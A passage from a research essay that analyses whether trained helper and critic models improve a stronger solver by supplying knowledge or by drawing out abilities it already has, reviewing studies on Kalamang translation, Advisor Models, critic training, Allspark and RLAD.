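Gemini translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It translated into Kalamang 3.6 points better with the whole book, but the difference fell to 0.7 when the researchers laid out the example sentences neatly with word-by-word glosses. Adding the explanations brought no significant benefit. The explanations did help when Gemini had nothing else, but they also contain Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well. Gemini seems to have gained mainly words and translated phrases rather than an understanding of the grammar.

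In translation, a helper that gives the solver the meaning of three words may help more than one that explains how Kalamang marks an object. Grammatical information can still help with other tasks, since Aycock and colleagues found that a compact list of the language's main grammatical features helped Gemini to recognise scrambled sentences.

They also repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, languages that Gemini had probably seen in training, though not often. Adding a book's examples to the prompt changed the score for translation into English by +22.0 points for Kalamang, +0.5 for Guarani and −0.3 for Nepali. We would expect this pattern from injection, since the gain is large where the solver lacks the knowledge and almost zero where it already has some. The books and test sentences differ between languages, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Without help, Gemini scored 65.2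 in Nepali but only 41.3 in Guarani, so a lack of room for improvement can hardly explain the tiny gain in Guarani.

Kalamang is a good control only while solvers can't translate it unaided. The benchmark's materials are public, and a newer model may have been trained on them. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves example questions out of its description partly to avoid leaking them. Before relying on the control, experimenters should ask each new solver to translate some sentences with no reference material in the prompt.

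### Advisor Models

Asawa and colleagues call their trained helpers Advisor Models, and tested them on tasks that range from knowledge no solver could have to skills that every solver had. The results come from two versions of the paper, written in 2025 and 2026:

| Task | Solver | Alone | With helper | Likely main source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden review-length preferences (reward) | GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.96 | Injection | Very high |
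| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | Injection | High |
| Kalamang to English (chrF) | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | Unclear | Low |
| MATH-500, 2025 version (accuracy) | GPT-4o mini | 62% | 65% | No clear gain | – |
| Software repair (steps taken) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Elicitation | Moderate |
| Tax questions (accuracy) | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% | Unclear | Low |

The preferences are the clearest case, because even a very capable solver can't work out from the name "Matei" that this person wants ten words. The gain should therefore persist with a stronger solver, and it did. In the 2025 version, a helper trained with GPT-4o mini earned a reward of about 0.90 with each of GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. A prompt optimiser that searched for one fixed instruction did no better than the solver alone.

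In a larger version with 100 invented people, the researchers put everyone's preferences into one fixed prompt, but GPT-4o mini's reward rose only from 0.62 to 0.63. With the helper, it reached 0.85. The long prompt gave the solver all the information it needed, but the solver could barely use it. A helper that picks out the relevant line from a list the solver already has is eliciting, though the same sentence would be injection if the solver didn't have the list.

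### Is the smaller Kalamang gain a ceiling effect?

In the Kalamang experiment, the prompt already contained translations of similar words and phrases from the book, so the helper could in principle have shown the solver how to use them, but the evidence favours injection. Asawa and colleagues read the instructions in the 2025 version and found that the helper wrote several complete translations and the solver chose among them. An untrained Llama helper brought no improvement (32.6, against 33.2 for GPT-4o mini alone), but after training on Kalamang sentences it raised the score to 42.5. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate by itself, and it scored 42.4, well above GPT-4o mini's unaided score. A helper of that size can evidently learn to supply better translations than GPT-4o mini writes alone.

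The same helper, trained with GPT-4o mini, added much less for stronger solvers. That looks like injection losing its value as the solver's own knowledge grows, but the stronger solvers also had less room to improve. One way to allow for this is to divide each gain by the distance from the unaided score to 51.6, the score of a person who had learned from the book:

| Solver | Alone | With helper | Gain | Share of the gap to 51.6 |
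|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | 12.7 | 69% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 | 4.9 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 1.6 | 30% |

GPT-5's gain is about an eighth of GPT-4o mini's, but the share of its gap that it closed is a little under half of GPT-4o mini's share. If GPT-5 had closed 69% of its gap, as GPT-4o mini did, it would have gained 3.7 points. GPT-5's smaller gap therefore accounts for about 9 of the 11.1 points by which the two gains differ, and other factors account for about 2.

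The human score is not a true ceiling, although that calculation treats it as one. Aycock and colleagues point out that the person may have learned from the test examples, and that the test contains only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. A fluent speaker would presumably score higher, and so might a model. If we measure the gap to the top of the scale instead, the helper closed 19% of it for GPT-4o mini and 3% for GPT-5, and the ceiling explains far less of the difference.

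The helper was also not trained with GPT-5 or Claude, and changing the solver can lower the reward even when no solver could know the answer. On the review-length task, for example, a helper trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward to 0.836, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4o mini. Training a separate helper for each solver would remove this difference.

The assisted scores fit injection fairly well, since all three solvers ended between 45.1 and 47.8 after starting up to 13 points apart. This would happen if they were choosing among translations of similar quality. Other evidence is enough to be confident about the source of GPT-4o mini's gain. The test is so small that GPT-5's 1.6-point gain could come from injection, elicitation or chance.

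### Tasks within the solver's reach

In mathematics, the solver already had much of the ability, so the helper had a fair chance to elicit it. The helper trained on 1,000 competition problems and could read the solver's first attempt before giving advice. The solver's score rose from 62% to 65% on 500 problems, but that is about one standard error, too little to count as a gain. The helper often wrote out a full solution, which the solver repeated with small changes. Asawa and colleagues call this "over-advising". They had hoped to teach the solver to reason better, and suggest that advice can supply a specific missing fact more easily than it can improve step-by-step deduction. Although this helper didn't elicit much, the solver may still have had ability left to elicit.

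The software task is the best candidate for elicitation. An AI agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash had to repair faults in a small program library. The researchers kept only training problems that the agent had solved at least once in five unaided attempts, so by a simple pass@k test it could already solve them. The helper's reward was 0 if the repair failed and between 0.5 and 1 if it succeeded, with higher rewards for fewer steps. With the helper's advice, the agent took about 25% fewer steps at an unchanged success rate. Gemini 3 Pro went from 31.7 steps to 26.3, or 17% fewer, and GPT-5 went from 8.1 to 7.1.

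In one published example, the helper wrote a long plan before training that included a proposed repair. After training, it told the agent to search the files for the word "statistics", which was already in the description of the fault. That advice adds almost no information, and any competent agent could have thought of it. But every problem came from the same library, so the helper could also have learned where that library's faults tend to be and passed that on. Testing advice from a helper trained on other libraries would help show whether the advice elicits an ability the agent already has or gives it knowledge about the library.

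The tax questions are the hardest to classify. The prompt gives the solver the complete filing instructions and a person's income and circumstances, so the helper has no tax rule to add. The helper could raise the score by pointing to a rule that the solver tends to overlook, which would be elicitation, or by working out the amount and stating it. In the 2025 version, with GPT-4.1 mini as the solver, the helper often did the whole calculation. It isn't obvious that a small helper could calculate well enough to raise GPT-5.2's score by 18 points, but we can't rule it out without the helper's own score on these questions. Part of the gain may also come from giving the solver a second try, since the helper responds to a first attempt.

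The test has only 25 questions, so the gain is fewer than five questions. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, which suggests they are averages over repeated runs, but repetition doesn't make up for having so few questions. Even if the helper had corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Repeated unaided attempts would be especially informative here, because a tax bill is an exact amount that a model is unlikely to guess. If GPT-5.2 sometimes calculated the right amount soundly on questions where the helper had corrected its answer, elicitation would be a credible explanation. If it never did in hundreds of attempts, the next step would be to check whether the helper's advice supplied the missing part of the calculation.

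## When the helper cannot solve the task

A helper that can never work out a tax bill cannot knowingly tell the solver how much a person owes. More generally, if the helper fails an item no matter how often it tries, and the solver gets it right only with the helper's instructions, the correct answer apparently came from the solver. A gain on such items looks like elicitation, and nobody has to decide whether a sentence in the instructions counts as a leak.

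A helper can know something useful about an item even if it can't solve it. Suppose both models answer 14 to the divisibility problem, because the helper counts only the multiples of 7 and the solver counts only the numbers that leave remainder 4. If the helper writes "there are 14 multiples of 7, and they all count", the solver can reach 28, which neither model found alone. This partial result is close to a reminder, since the solver could easily have counted the multiples itself. If the missing half were a lemma that the solver couldn't prove, the same kind of instruction would be injection.

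A helper may also identify the right income limit and still get every tax bill wrong because it can't do the arithmetic. On a multiple-choice question, it may always choose B but give good reasons for ruling out A. If it includes a guess in every instruction, some guesses will be right by luck. If it failed an item only before training, it may have memorised the answer since.

### Establishing that the helper cannot solve an item

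A low average score does not show that the helper is unable to solve every item, because a helper that is right 5% of the time may solve the same one item in twenty every time. Experimenters have to test the helper many times on each item, after its training has ended, and with everything it had when it wrote the instructions. If the helper is a critic, which reads the solver's first attempt and comments on it, the test has to include that attempt. The attempt may contain most of a solution, so a critic that fails when given only the problem may still solve it after reading the attempt.

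Even 200 failed attempts don't prove that the helper can't solve an item. A helper with a 1% success rate has a 13% chance of failing 200 times in a row (0.99²⁰⁰), so some "never solved" items will be ones it can occasionally solve. Fresh attempts give a fairer estimate of its success rate. Suppose experimenters select 100 of these items, draw 200 new answers to each, and find 20 correct ones among the 20,000. The helper's average success rate on these items is then about 0.1%. If the solver gains 12 items, lucky guesses in the instructions explain about a tenth of one item.

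That estimate assumes the helper is no better at working out answers while writing instructions than when asked for them directly. Experimenters can check this by giving each instruction, with its item, to a fresh copy of the helper. If the copy still fails where the solver succeeds, the solver probably did a substantial part of the work.

Problems with open-ended answers suit this test best. On four-option questions, a helper guessing at random would be right about 50 times in 200, so one that is never right must be systematically picking wrong options.

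### Checking can be easier than solving

A critic can often recognise a wrong answer that it couldn't correct. Multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors, and counting the words in an essay is easier than writing one of the required length. By the working definition, a reliable verdict is injected knowledge, because it gives the solver information it lacked about its attempt.

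Suppose a solver picks one of four options at random and a critic marks it wrong. Picking among the other three raises the solver's chance of being right from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. A verdict of "right" would give it 2 bits. Since the first guess is wrong three times in four, the verdict carries 0.75 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits on average. This information adds up quickly over repeated attempts. A solver that guesses at random, never repeats a guess and stops when the verdict is "right" scores 25% with one guess, 50% with two, 75% with three and 100% with four.

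On open-ended problems, a verdict of "wrong" rules out only one of many possible answers, but it also prompts the solver to try again. If the verdicts are reliable, a solver that is right in one attempt out of five will succeed within five independent attempts 67% of the time. In effect, a perfect checker raises the solver's accuracy to its pass@k. The solver produces the correct answer through its own ability but relies on injected knowledge to select it.

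Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that such verdicts explained several earlier reports of models improving their own answers. In those experiments, the model criticised and revised its answer until it matched the true label. When Huang and colleagues repeated this with up to two revisions, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question. Choosing at random among the untried options there would have corrected half of the mistakes and given 87.9%. On the same test, GPT-4 rose only from 82.0% to 85.5%, less than the 91.0% that random choices would have given.

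Without the labels, the gains disappeared. After two revisions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 74.7% on GSM8K and 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. These models are long out of date, but a critic experiment today can still go wrong in the same way if it uses the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

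Huang and colleagues also compared revision with simply retrying. Three copies of a GPT-3.5 model debated their answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%. In a writing task with set requirements, Huang and colleagues traced an earlier gain from revision to the feedback prompt, which explained the task better than the original prompt had. With a better original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after revising.

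### Critics weaker than the solver

Xie, Chen and colleagues trained a critic that improved a stronger solver without access to true labels at test time (*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The critic was Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate critiques written with access to each program's execution results. It was then trained with GRPO and rewarded when the revised program passed every test. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and revision stops when the verdict is "correct".

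The critic trained on its own programs, but the researchers also tested it on GPT-4o's. These are the results on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems. The repair and harm rates follow from the paper's counts and refer to one round of revision:

| Critic for GPT-4o | One round | Five rounds | Repair rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 20.61% | 2.9% | 9.4% |
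| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 19.52% | 4.4% | 18.8% |
| Trained Qwen2.5-Coder | 23.03% | 25.45% | 6.3% | 12.4% |

Retrying alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since GPT-4o had the same number of rounds with the other two critics and barely improved. But the inability argument requires that the critic couldn't solve the repaired problems itself, and these totals don't show that. Before training, the critic solved 7.88% of the problems by itself. That is far below GPT-4o's score but more than the 4.84-point gain after five rounds, so the repaired problems could all be ones the critic can solve.

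The benefit of training the critic also depended on the test. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, one round of critique raised GPT-4o's score from 32.32% to 33.39% with the trained critic and to 35.36% with the untrained one. The critic scored 30.54% on its own, only slightly below GPT-4o.

Xie and colleagues had earlier compared untrained critics of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which could see the results of running the programs. They concluded that critics weaker than the solver typically make its programs worse, but their figures for the three pairs with a weaker critic are more mixed, with relative changes of −9%, 0% and +30%. Information about correctness clearly helped. When Qwen2.5-Coder criticised its own programs, its score rose from 7.88% to only 8.36% without the test results, but to 11.76% with them. It also reached 11.76% with the trained critic,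 which did not see the test results.

A critic may help even when its verdicts are poor. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a reasoning model paired with a 7-billion-parameter critic trained by Xie and colleagues' method. The reasoning model initially scored 84.6% on MATH-500 and 21.6% on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics and finance. The critic judged answers correctly 84.8% and 21.3% of the time, about as often as if it had accepted every answer. The reasoning model still gained 7.4 points on TheoremQA. Accurate verdicts can hardly explain that gain, which could have come from the critic's advice or from the second attempt itself.

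*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a critic does not need to solve a problem if it can point the solver in a useful direction. The paper tested Qwen3-1.7B as critic and Qwen3-8B as solver on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The solver's accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems. The critic was weaker than the solver, solving 40.00% of the problems in one attempt, but it solved 73.33% at least once in 16 attempts.

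They describe the critiques as better than sampling more answers, but their comparison matches the number of final answers, and each criticised answer takes two solver calls. Matching the solver calls gives a different picture. The other two tests in the table used Phi-4 models, with 3.8 billion parameters for the critic and 14 billion for the solver. Each figure is the share of items with at least one correct final answer:

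| Test | Two answers, no critic | One answer, criticised and revised | Sixteen answers, no critic | Eight answers, criticised and revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 81.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 85.00% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 62.12% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 86.36% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.99% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 88.05% |

This comparison favours plain sampling, because it counts every unaided answer but only the revised version of each criticised answer. Even so, it leaves little evidence that the critic helped with mathematics. The gain on GPQA Diamond at the larger budget is also weak evidence, because the questions have four options and anything that makes the solver vary its answers more raises the chance that one of them is right.

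The improvement on IFEval is much larger. The test uses requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, so checking is easy. But most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on good criticism. Jin and colleagues reused one critique for all 16 answers to a question, choosing where possible one that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. With these "worst" critiques, the solver reached 87.99%, compared with 90.76% with normal critiques and 77.82% alone. About four fifths of the gain remained, and much of it may come from giving the solver a chance to revise. Asking it to revise without any critique would test this.

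Jin and colleagues then trained a solver to answer as it would after reading a critique. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so this selection brought information from the true answers into the training. On 121 other science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.22% to 42.67% at the best of ten checkpoints, but was 39.26% at the last.

### Allspark

In Liang, Wang and colleagues' *Allspark* (2026), the helper writes part of the reasoning. Two copies of a small model, the helper and a solver, take turns extending one chain of thought, and the solver writes the final answer. Only the helper learns from whether that answer is correct. After training, the researchers replace the solver with a stronger one that the helper has never worked with.

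The smaller experiment used Qwen3-1.7B as the helper, with passages of up to 256 tokens. The researchers compared it with an untrained copy and with one trained in the ordinary way to solve problems alone. They sampled one answer to each of 128 mathematics questions and 128 logical reasoning questions:

| Solver | Helper | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 81.3% | 73.4% |
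| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary training | 88.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Allspark training | 89.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary training | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Allspark training | 96.1% | 82.8% |

With the stronger solver, the Allspark helper raised the reasoning score by 1.6 points, or about two questions, and lowered the mathematics score by one question. Liang and colleagues also used these questions to choose which version of the helper to keep, though they did so with the smaller solver. The results don't establish any improvement over Qwen3-4B alone, but they are better evidence that training made the helper less harmful.

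The ordinarily trained helper scored 89.8% in mathematics by itself. With its help, Qwen3-4B also scored 89.8%, 7 points lower than it did alone. The solver may have followed the helper's reasoning even where its own would have been better. If a solver follows a helper this closely, the helper can pass on its answers without writing an instruction.

### Larger models on ARC-AGI-2

For the larger experiment, Liang and colleagues trained Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, on puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. They tested the helper on 96 other puzzles, with three attempts at each:

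| Solver | Gain in accuracy | Reasoning limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling (best setting with and without helper) | 3.5 points | 24,576 or 49,152 tokens |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.5 points | 49,152 tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, medium thinking | 17.7 points | 24,576 tokens |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, full thinking | 5.2 points | 49,152 tokens |

Inkling's score rose from 78.1% to 81.6%. In an earlier test with one attempt per puzzle, it scored 75.0% alone, 66.7% with an untrained helper and 76.0% with a partly trained one. The untrained Inkling-Small solved 60.4% of the same puzzles alone, so here too the helper could do the task.

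Different rules for ending an answer could explain some of the gains for Kimi and Nemotron, which look more impressive. With the helper, the evaluation program ends the solver's reasoning at the limit and prompts it for an answer. Without the helper, the solver has to stop reasoning and begin its answer by itself, and if it reaches the limit while still reasoning, it gives no answer and fails. Suppose Nemotron reached the limit this way in 25% of its unaided attempts and could have answered 70% of those correctly if prompted. Prompting it would then add 17.5 points without any contribution from the helper.

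Nemotron's larger gain under the tighter limit fits this explanation, but it also fits elicitation, since a solver that thinks less may have more unused ability. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing complete procedures, not just the presence of the helper. Running each solver alone with the same forced ending would separate the two explanations. Putting a second copy of the solver in the helper's place would show how much of the gain comes from alternating. This problem affects the Qwen experiment less because it matched the reasoning and answer limits.

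### What the Allspark helper wrote

The paper includes excerpts that show which kinds of help the smaller helper gave Qwen3-4B:

| Problem | Helper's contribution | Type | Solver alone → with helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of an octagon | Treat it as a square with its corners cut off | Reframing | Wrong → right |
| Product of two numbers, given their sum and the sum of their cubes | A substitution for a² + b² | Partial result | Right → right |
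| Program to split a tree into even-sized parts | The total number of vertices must be even | Partial result | Wrong → right |
| Passage about ferns | Option B claims too much | Eliminated option | Wrong → right |
| Passage about the lessons of history | Option A may be incorrect | Eliminated option | Wrong → right |
| Conclusion of an ethicist's argument | Option D in slightly different words | Stated answer | Wrong → right |
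| Program to spell out numbers | A faulty list of the tens | Mistake | Right → wrong |

The octagon problem is the best candidate for elicitation. The solver had just suggested that each corner triangle might have sides of 9 cm. The helper's sentence about cutting off corners contained no number, and the solver then did the whole calculation. In the ethicist example, Liang and colleagues credit the helper with identifying the ethicist's criticism as the conclusion, which the solver then distinguished from the supporting reason. But the helper's sentence, that the opposing argument is unconvincing because it ignores possible harms, nearly repeats the wording of the correct option. On the history passage, the helper also came close to stating the correct option when it said the argument challenged the idea of learning from history.

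These are selected cases, so they can't show how common each type is, and the researchers caution that they don't prove a particular passage changed the result. Experimenters could test this by stopping the shared reasoning just before the helper's passage, then letting the solver finish many times with and without it. They would also need to know how the helper answers these questions on its own. A helper that can solve the ethicist question may have passed on its answer, but one that always fails it may have produced the right phrase by chance.

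### Abstractions for a stronger solver

Qu and colleagues paired the trained helper from *RLAD* with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model much stronger at mathematics. o4-mini solved 80.38% of the problems without abstractions and 85.83% with them. A single attempt with abstractions also beat the best of four without them (84.77%), so a few more attempts would not have produced the same gain.

To keep answers out of the abstractions, the researchers told the helper not to reveal the solution and used another model to check for answers. For the abstractions made to test the idea and start the training, they also gave a model the abstraction without the problem, and it never found the answer in 16 attempts. This last check would catch "The answer is 28", but not the worked substitution for the divisibility problem, because a partial solution is of little use to a model that hasn't seen the problem.

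Partial solutions are a concern. Qu and colleagues point out that their reward would still be high if the helper learned to solve the problem itself. After training, the helper wrote noticeably more of what they call "blind-follow" abstractions, which are procedures that a solver can carry out without further insight. Their examples include general formulas for averages and for counting digits, which o4-mini surely knew. A less familiar procedure could supply the difficult part of a solution without stating the answer.

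The helper first learned from abstractions that o4-mini had written, so the gain may come partly from giving o4-mini its own knowledge back in a more useful form, which would be elicitation. One could test this by having o4-mini write abstractions for the test problems and then use them to solve those problems. This would also show whether the smaller helper adds anything.

Qu and colleagues don't report the trained helper's own accuracy. The closest figure they give is 33.75% on AIME 2025 for the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, the starting point for their own solver. The helper's own answers could account for the whole 5.45-point gain if it solved just 28% of the problems that o4-mini fails. Its overall accuracy can't show whether it solves that many of them.

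### What a zero solve rate excludes

None of these experiments reports the gain on items that the helper never solves. On such items, experimenters could rule out answers that the helper had worked out or memorised, and could put a limit on lucky guesses. They would still need to measure the effects of retrying, of verdicts, and of facts or partial results. Here are invented results for a critic and a solver on 100 items that the critic never solves:

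| Condition | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 30% |
| Revision without a critique | 34% |
| Revision after a random verdict | 35% |
| Revision after the critic's verdict alone | 42% |
| Critique without facts, results or eliminated options | 47% |
| Full critique | 54% |

The random verdict should be "wrong" as often as the critic's verdict is, so that it prompts the solver to change its answer equally often. Retrying and this prompting account for 5 of the 24 points gained, and general guidance accounts for another 5. These 10 points are probably elicitation. The critic's verdicts add 7 points of injected knowledge, even though the critic can't solve any of the items.

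The last 7 points come from facts, partial results and eliminated options. To tell whether these were reminders or new knowledge, experimenters can ask the solver about each fact separately and look for each partial result in its unaided attempts. The critic may have supplied something the solver lacked, even though neither model could have solved the problem alone.
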